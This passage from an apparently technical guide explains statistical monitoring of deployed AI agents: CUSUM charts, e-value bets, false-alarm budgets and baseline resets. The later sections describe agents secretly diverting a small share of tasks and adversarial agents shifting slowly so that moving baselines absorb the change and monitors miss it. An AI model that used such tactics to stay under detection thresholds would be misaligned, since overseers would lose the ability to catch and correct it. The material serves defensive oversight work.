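Arnold and colleagues built bets for forecasts of quantities, such as temperature or an agent's running time. They bet on u, the probability integral transform introduced earlier for durations, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. Any curve over that range with an area of one under it gives a fair bet. With the curve 2u, for example, a result at u = 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a result at u = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.4. This bet gains capital if tasks keep taking longer than forecast. Arnold and colleagues fit the curve to the earlier results before each new one, so the bet adapts to whatever error has appeared.

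In simulations with 360 forecasts, these tests detected miscalibration about as well as standard tests, provided they could stop as soon as the capital reached the limit. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting bias and worse at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow. If the bettor could report her capital only after all 360 forecasts, her test was weaker than the standard tests.

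They then tested about five years of daily forecasts for 22 German weather stations. The 24-hour wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed at the end of 2011, so the histogram for the full period looked nearly perfect. The bettor, who started with one dollar, had more than $10 million when the change came, which would happen by luck at most once in ten million. She then lost almost all of it, so an operator who looked only at the final figures would have missed the problem.

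### When outcomes arrive late

Multiplying the factors is safe only if each outcome is known before the next forecast. If three copies of the coding agent work at once, three outcomes are always pending, and a server fault could make all three tasks fail together. Even if each forecast was right given what was known at the time, the product of the three factors could average more than one.

Arnold and colleagues' correction splits the forecasts into h sequences, where h is the number of steps from a forecast to its outcome. With h = 3, tasks 1, 4, 7 and so on form one sequence, tasks 2, 5, 8 another, and tasks 3, 6, 9 the last. The bettor divides her dollar equally among the sequences. Within each sequence, every outcome is known before the next forecast, so she multiplies the factors as usual.

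To raise an alarm at any time, the operator averages the highest value each sequence has reached, counting each as if it had started with $1, and compares the average with a stricter limit:

e × ln h / α

Here e is 2.718. For a 5% risk, the limit rises from 20 to about 60 when h is 3 and about 135 when h is 12. The operator can avoid the stricter limit by stopping the bets and waiting for the outstanding outcomes before reading the average capital.

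When outcomes take a long time to arrive, the correction is too slow to be useful. If they take a week and the agent does 50 tasks a day, there are 350 sequences, and each gets one new result a week. If it is plausible that pending tasks succeed or fail independently, the operator would do better to assume this and multiply the factors in the order of the forecasts.

### Inflation forecasts

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied these tests to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They went through historical data month by month, using nine models to predict inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They treated an e-value of about 100 as a clear rejection and compared the results with those of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full period.

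The clearest case was a model that predicts euro-area inflation one month ahead from a few factors common to many economic series. Its full-period test showed no sign of a problem, with a p-value of 0.815. The e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period, then climbed sharply from late 2022 to about ten million because the model's forecasts had become too narrow for the inflation surge. The same kind of model for the United States had a full-period p-value of 0.97, but its e-value reached about 10,000 in the 1990s. Its forecasts were too wide then and too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two errors largely cancelled out over the full period.

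Nine models, three regions and four horizons made 108 combinations, so a limit of 100 could produce about one false rejection by chance, but values in the millions are far above that limit.

The sequential test also missed evidence that the full-period test found. For the US model that assumes inflation won't change, the full-period test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005 at longer horizons, while the e-values showed little evidence. This is partly because the correction for late outcomes splits the outcomes into separate sequences. For euro-area forecasts 12 months ahead, each of the twelve sequences contains only about 14 outcomes. However, the full-period test's small p-values may overstate the evidence, because the test assumes independent results and forecasts that look several months ahead overlap.

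### Comparing an agent with its own past

All these bets assume that a healthy agent's corrected forecasts are calibrated. Conformal test martingales avoid that assumption by ranking each new error score among all the scores so far. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank. Dividing its rank by the number of scores, with some randomisation to break ties and smooth out the steps, gives a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bettor can bet on these numbers as she did on running times. An agent that has always been overconfident causes no alarm, but one whose errors start to grow produces a run of high ranks.

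Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an agent. If hard tasks tend to arrive on Mondays, or the agent improves as its memory fills up, the order of the scores matters even though nothing is wrong. Each new bad score also adds less evidence as bad scores accumulate. After 100 healthy tasks and 900 bad ones, most of the comparison scores are bad, so another bad score looks ordinary.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, extend e-detectors to text and images, for which nobody can list in advance everything that might change. Before each new item, the bettor chooses a function f that she expects to be higher after the change. Her return r is the value of f on the new item minus its average over a calibration set of healthy examples. The monitor then computes

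M = (previous M + 1) × (1 + λr)

where λ, the share of capital at stake, was 0.5 in their experiments. One bettor trained a classifier to separate recent items from older ones. Another used GPT-4.1-mini to suggest yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

In one experiment, the share of reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The bettor with the language model found the right question, and only a monitor that had been told the true change was faster. Another experiment used notes drafted by an AI scribe in a hospital's rheumatology department, from 60 days before and after a known update. All the adaptive bettors were much faster than conformal monitors with fixed scores, and the classifier beat the language model, probably because the update changed the notes in many ways at once. The language model's questions were still useful to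 the hospital's staff. They showed that after the update, doctors less often needed to restructure the drafts or cut unnecessary material, which matched what many of the rheumatologists reported.

An operator could use this method to watch an agent's task descriptions for a change in the workload, without waiting for outcomes. The operator could also use it to track prediction errors, with f as the error score. The guarantee on false alarms is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set. Thirty examples were enough in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but would be risky for the coding agent. A sample of 30 tasks from a healthy agent has a 16% chance of containing six failures or fewer, instead of the expected nine. If it contains six, the bet on more failures is no longer fair, and a healthy agent would typically set off an alarm within about a week, even with the limit at 21,000.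 The method also assumes that the items are independent, which may not hold for an agent with memory.

### Stopping a single run

The same mathematics also applies to a single task while the agent is still working on it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts from a verifier, a model that scores the run after every step. It tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed. The test statistic is how common the scores so far are among failed runs, divided by how common they are among successful ones. Simple classifiers trained on earlier runs estimate this ratio at each step.

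Because the ratio is only an estimate, the bet may not be fair and Ville's inequality may not hold. In the experiments, a test that relied on a version of Ville's inequality raised too many false alarms on several datasets. E-valuator instead takes the highest ratio from each run in a set of successful runs and chooses a limit that few of these ratios exceed, with a margin that accounts for the size of the set. With the team's settings, a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 116 successful runs.

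The method was tested with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the tests allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a limit set from successful runs | 12% | 36% |

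Stopping runs early on a set of mathematics problems kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. That saving is modest for the accuracy lost, although the other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy. A false-alarm rate of 31% would be far too high for an operator who has to investigate every alarm.

Calibrated scores don't solve this problem on their own. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a calibrated verifier that scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and the rest at 0.5. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded. Each low-scoring run has only a 0.5% chance of success, but there are so many of them that they account for about half of all successes.

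E-valuator doesn't test for changes from one task to the next, so it can't replace a drift monitor. It also needs scores that differ between successes and failures, and Claude's confidence barely differed between them in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment.

### Charts and bets compared

For the coding agent, the methods compare as follows. The waits are approximate averages, starting with no evidence accumulated except where stated.

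| Method | What must hold for a healthy agent | Guarantee | Tasks to detect halved odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 6.8 | Calibrated forecasts, all 0.70; independent outcomes | False alarms about 21,000 tasks apart | 105 |
| e-SR, limit 21,000 | Each forecast right given the past | False alarms at least 21,000 tasks apart; early ones rare | 115 |
| e-CUSUM, limit 21,000 | Same as e-SR | Same as e-SR | 160 |
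| One bet from the start, limit $20 | Same as e-SR | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 55, or 1,000 if the odds halve after 1,000 healthy tasks |
| Conformal test with restarts | Exchangeable scores | Average interval at least the chosen limit | Depends on the scores |
| Monitoring-by-betting | Independent items like those in the calibration set | Approaches the chosen interval as the calibration set grows | Depends on the function f |

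The CUSUM is the fastest method that can detect a change at any time, as Moustakides's proof would suggest. But e-SR takes only about ten tasks longer, and its limit stays valid when the forecasts vary from task to task, whereas a CUSUM would need a new simulation at every step. The extra delay is worth accepting for an agent whose forecasts vary and whose outcomes arrive promptly.

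## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to wait longer for true ones, though often not much longer. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D

Here γ is the average run length and D measures how much information each outcome carries about the change. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer always adds the same number of tasks to the delay.

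### How much one outcome reveals

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the chance of success moves from p to g,

D = g ln(g/p) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − p))

The two logarithms are the scores that the calibration CUSUM gives to a success and a failure, so D is the average score per task after the change. When the coding agent's odds of success halve, its success rate falls from 70% to 54% and D is 0.0575. On tasks forecast at 95%, halving the odds lowers the success rate only to 90.5%, and D is 0.017. The same fault would take more than three times as long to detect on those tasks.

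An operator who wants false alarms to be at least 10,000 tasks apart on average can use a CUSUM with a threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.21. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains Lorden's proof that this threshold guarantees that spacing. After the odds halve, the CUSUM's sum climbs by 0.0575 a task, so it takes about 9.21/0.0575 = 160 tasks, or 3.2 days, to reach the threshold.

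This threshold is cautious. If every forecast is 0.70 and outcomes are independent, the real interval between false alarms is about 240,000 tasks. A chart tuned to an interval of exactly 10,000 tasks would catch the fault in about 92 tasks. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that finding such an exact threshold usually takes simulation. In their simulations, the worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, at the slope that Lorden's law predicts.

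Real detectors can be much slower than the law's minimum delay. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the law to detecting the token where a made-up passage begins in a language model's text. With false alarms 100 tokens apart, the minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens on the passages it caught, and it caught only 24% of them. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the estimated information in each token. The law also assumes that a change lasts, but these passages averaged only about 11 tokens. Similarly, an agent's fault that clears up after 100 tasks could end before the alarm.

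### A thousand agents

If a coding agent completes 50 tasks a day, a guarantee of at least 10,000 tasks between false alarms means at least 200 days between them. A thousand such agents may together raise up to 5 false alarms a day, or 35 a week. If one agent a week truly changes, then at that maximum rate fewer than 3% of investigations would find a real change.

Allowing the whole fleet one false alarm a week requires a run length of 350,000 tasks. The threshold rises to 12.77 and the delay to about 222 tasks, or 4.4 days. False alarms become 35 times rarer, but detection takes 62 more tasks, during which the faulty agent fails about ten more times than a healthy one would. The longer delay is worth accepting unless single failures are very harmful.

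A faulty model update may affect many agents at once. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, describe a procedure that lowers the limit for evidence against each agent as more agents reach it together. Suppose the operator reports the suspect agents at some point during a week, and wants at most 10% of those named to be healthy, on average. If one agent stands out alone, its running ratio, before taking logarithms, must reach 3.5 million. If 100 agents stand out together, each ratio must reach only 35,000. By the delay law, halved odds would take about 262 tasks to reach the higher limit and 182 to reach the lower one. The agents don't have to be independent, but the evidence about each must remain valid given the records of all the others.

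### Changes too small to catch

If the coding agent diverts 2% of its tasks to some other purpose and those tasks fail, its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.686, and D is only 0.00046. With the threshold at 9.21, detection takes about 20,000 tasks, or 400 days, which is twice the guaranteed time between false alarms.

A delay that long shows that the formula doesn't apply here, since Lorden's result holds only when false alarms are rare enough for the size of the change. A chart tuned exactly to this change, with false alarms 10,000 tasks apart, would need about 2,500 tasks, or 50 days, to detect it. At the fleet's run length of 350,000 tasks, it would need about 9,000 tasks, or six months. Both figures assume that the operator knows the healthy success rate exactly. If the operator's estimate is off by 1.4 percentage points, a healthy agent looks the same as the faulty one.

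For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so an agent that diverts 1% of its tasks is about four times as hard to detect as one that diverts 2%. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies the same law for an adversary who deliberately keeps the change hard to detect.

Recording a more direct sign of the change speeds up detection far more than loosening the threshold. Suppose the operator also records whether each task changed files outside its assigned folder, and the diverted tasks raise the share that did from 0.1% to 2.1%. For this record D is 0.044, so with the same threshold of 9.21 the operator detects the change in about 210 tasks. This works only if the operator was already recording the behavior that changed.

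### What an average run length hides

When false alarms average one every 10,000 tasks, one can still come much sooner. On most charts the wait is roughly exponential, so half of all false alarms would come within about 6,900 tasks, and the chance of one in the first 30 days is 14%. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found that a small baseline sample makes very early false alarms even more likely.

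*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) compares the exponential calculation with records of patients after heart attacks. With an average run length of 180 measurements, the calculation gives a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60. The monitor raised an alarm that early for 39% of the patients who survived. With a stricter limit and an average run length of about 1,200, the calculated chance was 5%, but the monitor raised an alarm that early for 23% of survivors. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also changed, though by less. Similarly, some alarms on an agent that turns out to be working well may reflect real but harmless changes.

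The operator can limit the probability of a false alarm instead of setting the average wait before one. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a limit on the highest probability of a false alarm in any window of a given length. To keep that probability to 5% in any 30 days, the coding agent would need an average run length of about 29,000 tasks, and the delay in detecting halved odds would be about 179 tasks.

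The single bet limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, which is much stricter. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that any such limit below 100% makes the average run length infinite, because a healthy agent may never set off an alarm.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often agents change, so the operator can't work it out from the average run length alone. If no agent ever changes, every alarm is false, however long the average run length. The operator can estimate how often agents change only by investigating alarms and recording the results.

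### Tasks that fail together

The numerical limits above don't allow for failures that cluster, as they might during an outage at a package server. Suppose conditions vary from day to day, so that the outcomes of any two tasks on the same day have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the daily number of successes is then 3.45 times as large (1 + 49 × 0.05), and the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 6.0. The lower limit of the three-sigma chart then produces a false alarm about every two and a half weeks, instead of once in 422 days.

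A weaker guarantee holds under some kinds of dependence. If the probability of a false alarm on each check is at most α, whatever happened on earlier checks, the average run length is at least 1/α. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that the average run length is still at least about 1/(2α) if each check meets the limit α only when considered on its own. The daily chart no longer meets even this condition, because correlation has raised its chance of a false alarm on every check from 0.24% to nearly 6%.

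*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory with correlated measurements, where standard charts would have stopped production far more often than the existing rules did. If measurements were independent, waiting for two signals in a row before stopping would lengthen the average time between false alarms from 12.3 hours of production to about 229 days. The gain is smaller when measurements are correlated, because the conditions behind one signal often last long enough to cause another.

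A better approach is to include the correlation in the model of healthy behaviour. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) uses the errors left after predicting each measurement from earlier ones, and sets the limits by simulation. For the coding agent, the operator could simulate healthy records by drawing whole days from the baseline, which keeps each day's failures together. Adjusting the forecasts for recent failures also helps, but an adjustment that responds too quickly will hide a real fault. Correlation slows detection as well, because a failure that shares its cause with the previous one adds less evidence.

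### Several charts per agent

An operator might run the four calibration charts on each agent, along with others for running time, token use and rule violations. If an agent has ten charts, each with a guaranteed run length of 10,000 tasks, together they could raise a false alarm every 1,000 tasks. Raising each chart's run length to 100,000 restores the guarantee of 10,000 tasks for the ten charts together and adds about 40 tasks to the delay in detecting halved odds.

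The charts don't need equal shares of the false alarms. Halme and Koivunen describe thresholds that give each possible change its own weight. The operator could allot half of the false alarms to the chart for halved odds by setting its run length to 20,000 and those of the other nine charts to 180,000 each. The delay for halved odds would then rise by only 12 tasks, but the other charts would become slower.

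Checking more often within a task also creates more chances for a false alarm. Itkin's texts averaged about 120 tokens, so keeping false alarms to 1% of texts would require a rate of roughly 0.01% per token. Before setting a threshold, an operator who checks every step an agent takes should decide whether the acceptable rate is per step, per task or per day.

### The cost of an alarm and the cost of a delay

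The best threshold depends on three quantities. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm, r the chance per task that the agent changes, and c the extra cost of each task it does while the fault goes unnoticed. The average cost per task is approximately

F/γ + r × c × ln γ / D

It is lowest when

γ = F × D / (r × c)

Suppose an investigation costs $200 and a failed task costs $20. Halving the odds of success causes 0.16 extra failures per task, so c is about $3.20. If one of the thousand agents changes each week, r is 1 in 350,000. The best run length is then about 1.25 million tasks.

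| Run length | False alarms a week, at most | Delay in tasks | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35 | 160 | $7,500 |
| 350,000 | 1 | 222 | $920 |
| 1.25 million | 0.3 | 244 | $840 |
| 10 million | 0.04 | 280 | $910 |

In this example, a much too strict threshold costs little more than the best one, while a much too loose threshold costs about nine times as much as the best. If each failed task cost $1,000, the best run length would fall to about 25,000, with up to 14 false alarms a week and a delay of 176 tasks. Operators rarely know these costs precisely, but the delay depends on them only logarithmically, so errors in the estimates change it fairly little.

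The formula assumes that each extra task of delay does the same harm. But an agent that is corrupting a shared database may do more damage with each task than with the one before, because other work builds on the errors. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's version of the CUSUM, which is designed for harm that grows exponentially with the delay. This version adds a constant to the sum at every step, which puts more weight on avoiding long delays.

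### Responding in stages

A single threshold treats evidence just below it the same as no evidence. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that the running ratio behind the CUSUM and the e-detectors is a graded measure of evidence. The ratio can therefore guide a series of responses instead of a single alarm.

For the thousand agents, the stages might look like this:

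| Running ratio | False alarms, at most | Delay for halved odds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 a day | 120 tasks | Automatically check the tools and model version, and add test tasks |
| 10,000 | 5 a day | 160 tasks | Have a person read the recent failures |
| 350,000 | 1 a week | 222 tasks | Pause the agent's normal work and investigate fully |

Each climb counts as one alarm until the CUSUM returns to zero. The limits still need the adjustments for correlated tasks and multiple charts, and the resulting false alarm rates should be checked in trials on real agents (see "Testing the monitor on known failures").

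Early responses can also shorten the wait by adding test tasks. The delay law measures the wait in tasks rather than days, so 50 extra test tasks a day would cut the time between the lowest and highest stages from two days to one. The agent's forecasts on the test tasks need their own correction for overconfidence. Test tasks remain useful after the operator pauses the agent's normal work, because an idle agent produces no further evidence about what went wrong.

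## Setting the baseline and deciding when to reset it

Control charting sets a baseline in Phase I and monitors against it in Phase II. The examples so far have assumed that the operator knows the coding agent's true success rate, 70%, and corrects the agent's forecasts to match. In practice, the operator estimates this rate from a limited number of tasks, and even a small error in the estimate can greatly change how often the chart raises false alarms.

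### How many tasks a baseline needs

The standard error of a success rate p, estimated from n independent tasks, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 tasks and a 70% success rate, that is √(0.21/100), or 4.6 percentage points. About a third of 100-task baselines would miss the true rate by more than this. The table shows how such errors affect the CUSUM for halved odds, with its threshold at 6.8 and a true success rate of 0.70.

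| Estimated success rate | Average tasks between false alarms | Average tasks to detect halved odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.654 (one standard error too low) | 540,000 | 200 |
| 0.70 (correct) | 21,000 | 105 |
| 0.746 (one standard error too high) | 1,300 | 70 |

If the agent happened to do well during the baseline period, the operator gets a false alarm about every 26 days instead of every 422. If it happened to do badly, real faults take nearly twice as long to detect.

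Averaging over possible baselines hides the problem. The mean of the three false-alarm intervals is about 190,000 tasks, which looks much safer than the intended 21,000 only because one interval is very long. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. Any guarantee about false alarms should therefore include the size of the baseline used to set the limits.

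Reducing the baseline's standard error to one percentage point takes 0.21/0.01², or 2,100 tasks, which is 42 days of work for the coding agent. If the baseline is then off by one point in either direction, false alarms are between 11,000 and 42,000 tasks apart. If tasks on the same day have the correlation of 0.05 considered earlier, the baseline needs 3.45 times as many tasks, or about 7,200. Collecting them would take nearly five months, and many agents will have had a model update by then.

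Published advice on baseline size varies widely. Wheeler's 1996 magazine column *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?* sees little point in revising limits already based on more than 50 values. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) describes older advice to use about 300 measurements, and later work on charts for variability that often called for several thousand. These figures differ partly because they serve different aims. Wheeler wanted limits good enough to prompt the right action. The figure of 300 was meant to make charts perform properly on average, while the later figures account for how much a chart's performance varies from one user's baseline to another's. An operator with a single agent has only one baseline, so the larger figures are the relevant ones.

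The rarer the failures, the more tasks the baseline needs. Estimating a 30% failure rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 230 tasks, while a 1% rate takes 9,900. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, found that estimation error affects a CUSUM of successes and failures more than a comparable Shewhart-type chart. When the necessary baseline is impractically large, they recommend monitoring a continuous quantity instead, which for an agent could be running time.

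An operator who can't wait for a large baseline can raise the threshold to allow for the uncertainty in a small one. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) describes how to choose the increase. The operator simulates many baselines of the same size as the real one, calculates the threshold each would have needed, and picks an increase large enough for, say, 90% of them.

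Gandy and Kvaløy describe the extra delay as modest, but in their main example they aim to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with false alarms 100 observations apart. The coding agent's fault is much smaller relative to the noise, and its false alarms are meant to be much rarer. With a 100-task baseline, the same 90% assurance would raise the threshold from 6.8 to about 21 and the delay in detecting halved odds from 105 tasks to about 360. With a 2,100-task baseline, the threshold would be about 7.8 and the delay about 123 tasks.

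### Agents that are supposed to change

A fixed baseline assumes that a healthy agent keeps behaving the same way. An agent with a memory learns from its work, so its behavior may change even while it is healthy. The operator could instead use a moving baseline, comparing each new result with results from a recent window, such as the last 30 days.

Helm and colleagues compared the two on a simulated group of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered 50 questions. Of these, 40 had permanent answers and 10, such as questions about the weather, had answers that changed. Each agent started with some of the answers in a database and learned the rest by questioning the others. When the agents did not favour recent memories, their accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories stayed much more accurate, but their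 behaviour never stabilised.

The chart tracked the agents' answers rather than their prediction errors. The researchers converted the answers into vectors, measured how the vectors differed between agents and over time, and reduced the state of the whole group to one number per step. They set fixed limits using steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. Limits based on the previous 200 steps shifted as the group changed, and the number mostly stayed inside them.

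Prediction errors may work better than this measure did when the agent is learning, because a fixed baseline stays valid as long as the agent's forecasts rise along with its success rate.

### How a moving baseline absorbs a fault

A moving baseline treats recent performance as healthy, so a lasting drop eventually stops showing up. Suppose the coding agent's odds of success halve, so that its daily successes fall from 35 to 27, and the baseline is the average of the last 30 days. On the first day, the agent is 8 successes below its baseline. After 15 days, half the window comes from the faulty period, so the baseline has dropped to 31 and the gap to 4. After 30 days, the baseline is 27 and the gap is zero.

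Helm and colleagues prove that this happens with any lasting shift. Their chart raises an alarm when the latest reading is too many standard deviations from the window's average. Once the window contains only readings from after the shift, the reading and the average have moved by the same amount, so the difference between them is what it would have been without the shift. The chance of an alarm then returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate, and the chart can no longer detect the shift.

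For the coding agent, a 30-day window is long enough to catch halved odds, which the daily three-sigma chart detects in about three days. But even with a fixed baseline, the chart takes 48 days on average to detect a fall in the success rate from 0.70 to 0.65. With the 30-day moving baseline, it has only about a one-in-five chance of raising an alarm before the fall becomes part of the baseline.

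A CUSUM has the same problem if the operator keeps re-estimating its reference from recent data, because the deviations it adds up shrink as faulty results enter the window. Once faulty results fill the window, the deviations average zero again and the sum tends to fall. The CUSUM still has an advantage over a Shewhart chart because it accumulates evidence while the window is filling. But if the change is gradual, the deviations may never exceed the CUSUM's allowance, and then no evidence builds up.

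Stale notes in an agent's memory could cause a decline of this kind. Suppose they lower the coding agent's success rate by one percentage point a month. The average of the last 30 days is then only about half a point above the current rate, but the CUSUM for halved odds tends to rise only when the gap exceeds about eight points. After a year the success rate is 58%, yet a chart with this moving baseline is only slightly more likely to have raised an alarm than it would be for a healthy agent. With an accurate fixed baseline, the same CUSUM would usually raise an alarm within five months.

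### What Helm and colleagues prove about slow adversaries

A gradual change can also be deliberate. In the simulations, one of the five agents behaved normally at first and later began to give a planted answer. The moving chart clearly detected an abrupt switch but largely missed a gradual one, as its limits moved with the group, even though the other agents ended up less accurate. Some much larger simulations used a simple rule in place of the language model. In some of these, a small minority of such agents corrupted most of the others' memories without making alarms more frequent. In others, alarms became somewhat more frequent.

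The theory behind this result assumes that healthy readings are independent and follow one unchanging distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge is not true even of their own simulations. The result about absorbed shifts also assumes that the shift doesn't change the spread of the readings. The theorem about adversaries adds three conditions on how misbehaviour affects the measured state of the group. Roughly, the effect must grow on average in proportion to the amount of misbehaviour, become more predictable with more adversaries, and be small at each step if misbehaviour is rare. The paper does not derive these conditions from how agents behave.

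Under those assumptions, it proves that enough adversaries, moving slowly enough, can shift the group by any amount up to a ceiling while the chance of an alarm at each step stays close to the false-alarm rate. It also argues that fixed limits have the opposite problem, raising false alarms after any legitimate change larger than they allow. The proof overstates how often this happens. A change that only just exceeds a limit would put about half the readings outside it, not nearly all of them, though a chart with that many false alarms is still useless.

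Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate change and detect every adversary. Their theorems cover charts that use only the readings, but an operator often has other information, such as when the model was updated and which tools were added.

### Updating with care

Some methods add new data to the baseline only when the data look healthy. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) simulated charts whose small initial baselines grew during monitoring. When the process stayed healthy, a chart that began with five samples ended up about as reliable as one built from 2,000 samples.

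When the process sometimes shifted by half a standard deviation, the CUSUM's false alarms remained about 344 samples apart, almost the same as with a large, clean baseline, as long as the operator could trace the shift back to its start after an alarm and remove the affected data. Without that cleanup, false alarms came every 189 to 226 samples.

A more cautious rule adds a stretch of data to the baseline only after it passes a check. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, found that the check often let shifted data through. With 50 baseline measurements and a shift of half a standard deviation, over 60% of Shewhart charts absorbed shifted data before they raised an alarm. Updating sometimes improved detection anyway, because limits based on 50 measurements have to be wide to allow for uncertainty, and extra data, even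 slightly contaminated, let the chart narrow them. With 500 or more measurements, updating often made detection worse. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, made updates less likely when a change seemed to be under way, which improved the detection of small and early shifts.

These results suggest letting the coding agent's baseline grow to about 2,000 tasks and then freezing it, with a raised threshold and a person checking each new batch until then. That figure is higher than 500 because a success or failure carries less information than a measurement, and the faults the monitor is meant to detect are small.

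### When to reset

The operator can then run a moving baseline beside the frozen one. The moving baseline detects sudden changes in an agent that is still learning, and the frozen one shows how far the agent has drifted in total. If nothing has changed and tasks are independent, the success rate over the last 30 days should nearly always be within five percentage points of the rate in a frozen baseline of 2,100 tasks. If tasks on the same day are correlated as assumed earlier, the margin is about nine points. A larger gap needs an explanation, even if comparison with the moving baseline has raised no alarm.

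This arrangement doesn't remove the dilemma, because legitimate learning will still set off the frozen chart. It does mean that a person has to look at the change before it becomes the new normal. Wheeler passes on four questions for that person, from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

1. Is the behaviour distinctly different from before?
2. Is the reason for the change known?
3. Is the new behaviour desirable?
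4. Should it continue?

The operator should reset the baseline only if all four answers are yes. Suppose a model update cuts the coding agent's success rate from 70% to 60%. The cause is known, but the result is undesirable, so the operator should fix or reverse the update and leave the baseline alone. If the rate falls and nobody knows why, a reset would stop the chart from signaling a drop that still needs explaining. Franck and colleagues likewise advise against simply recalibrating the forecasts after an alarm. They suggest first checking whether someone changed the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions have changed, and whether new kinds of case have appeared.

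The reason for a reset should come from a dated record, such as a log of model updates, new tools and changes to the prompt. It is easy to think of a plausible cause after an alarm, and much harder to find one in a log that people filled in beforehand. A person should approve the reset, and the agent should not be able to edit the log or trigger a reset itself. (Other ways an agent might game the monitor come up in "Agents that try to pass the monitor".)

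The new baseline should contain only tasks done after the change. A new model needs its own baseline, since baselines may not transfer between models, as "Testing the monitor on known failures" explains. Until the new baseline has enough tasks, the operator needs to use the raised threshold again and should expect slower detection.

Old baselines are still worth keeping after a reset, because a series of resets can hide a gradual decline, just as a slow moving baseline can. If the operator accepts a two-point fall at each of five resets, the agent has lost ten points, even though no single fall looked serious. Comparing each proposed baseline with the first one, as well as with the latest, shows the total decline.

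None of these rules helps with a fault that was there from the start. If the coding agent was already diverting 2% of its tasks during Phase I, the baseline includes the diversion, and the chart won't flag it for as long as it continues. The operator has to look for such faults another way before freezing the baseline, such as by having someone read the full records of randomly chosen tasks. A sample of 150 tasks would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted task, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

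## Testing the monitor on known failures

Most of the delays and false-alarm rates given so far are calculated from assumptions about independence and calibration that a real agent may not meet. An operator can check these figures by running the monitor on records where it is already known whether anything changed, when, and by how much.

### Setting up the test

The easiest test to run replays old logs through the monitor, one task at a time and in their original order. The logs must contain a fault with known dates. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such faults, each caused by a separate change that made the company's coding agent worse for some users. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on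 a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. Overlapping faults that each affect only part of the traffic are a harder test for the monitor than a single fault that affects all of it at once.

Testing the monitor on old logs requires predictions. If the logs don't contain any but the operator saved the starting state of each task, a copy of the original model can still generate them. This works only if the provider still offers that version and the copy can't see how the tasks turned out.

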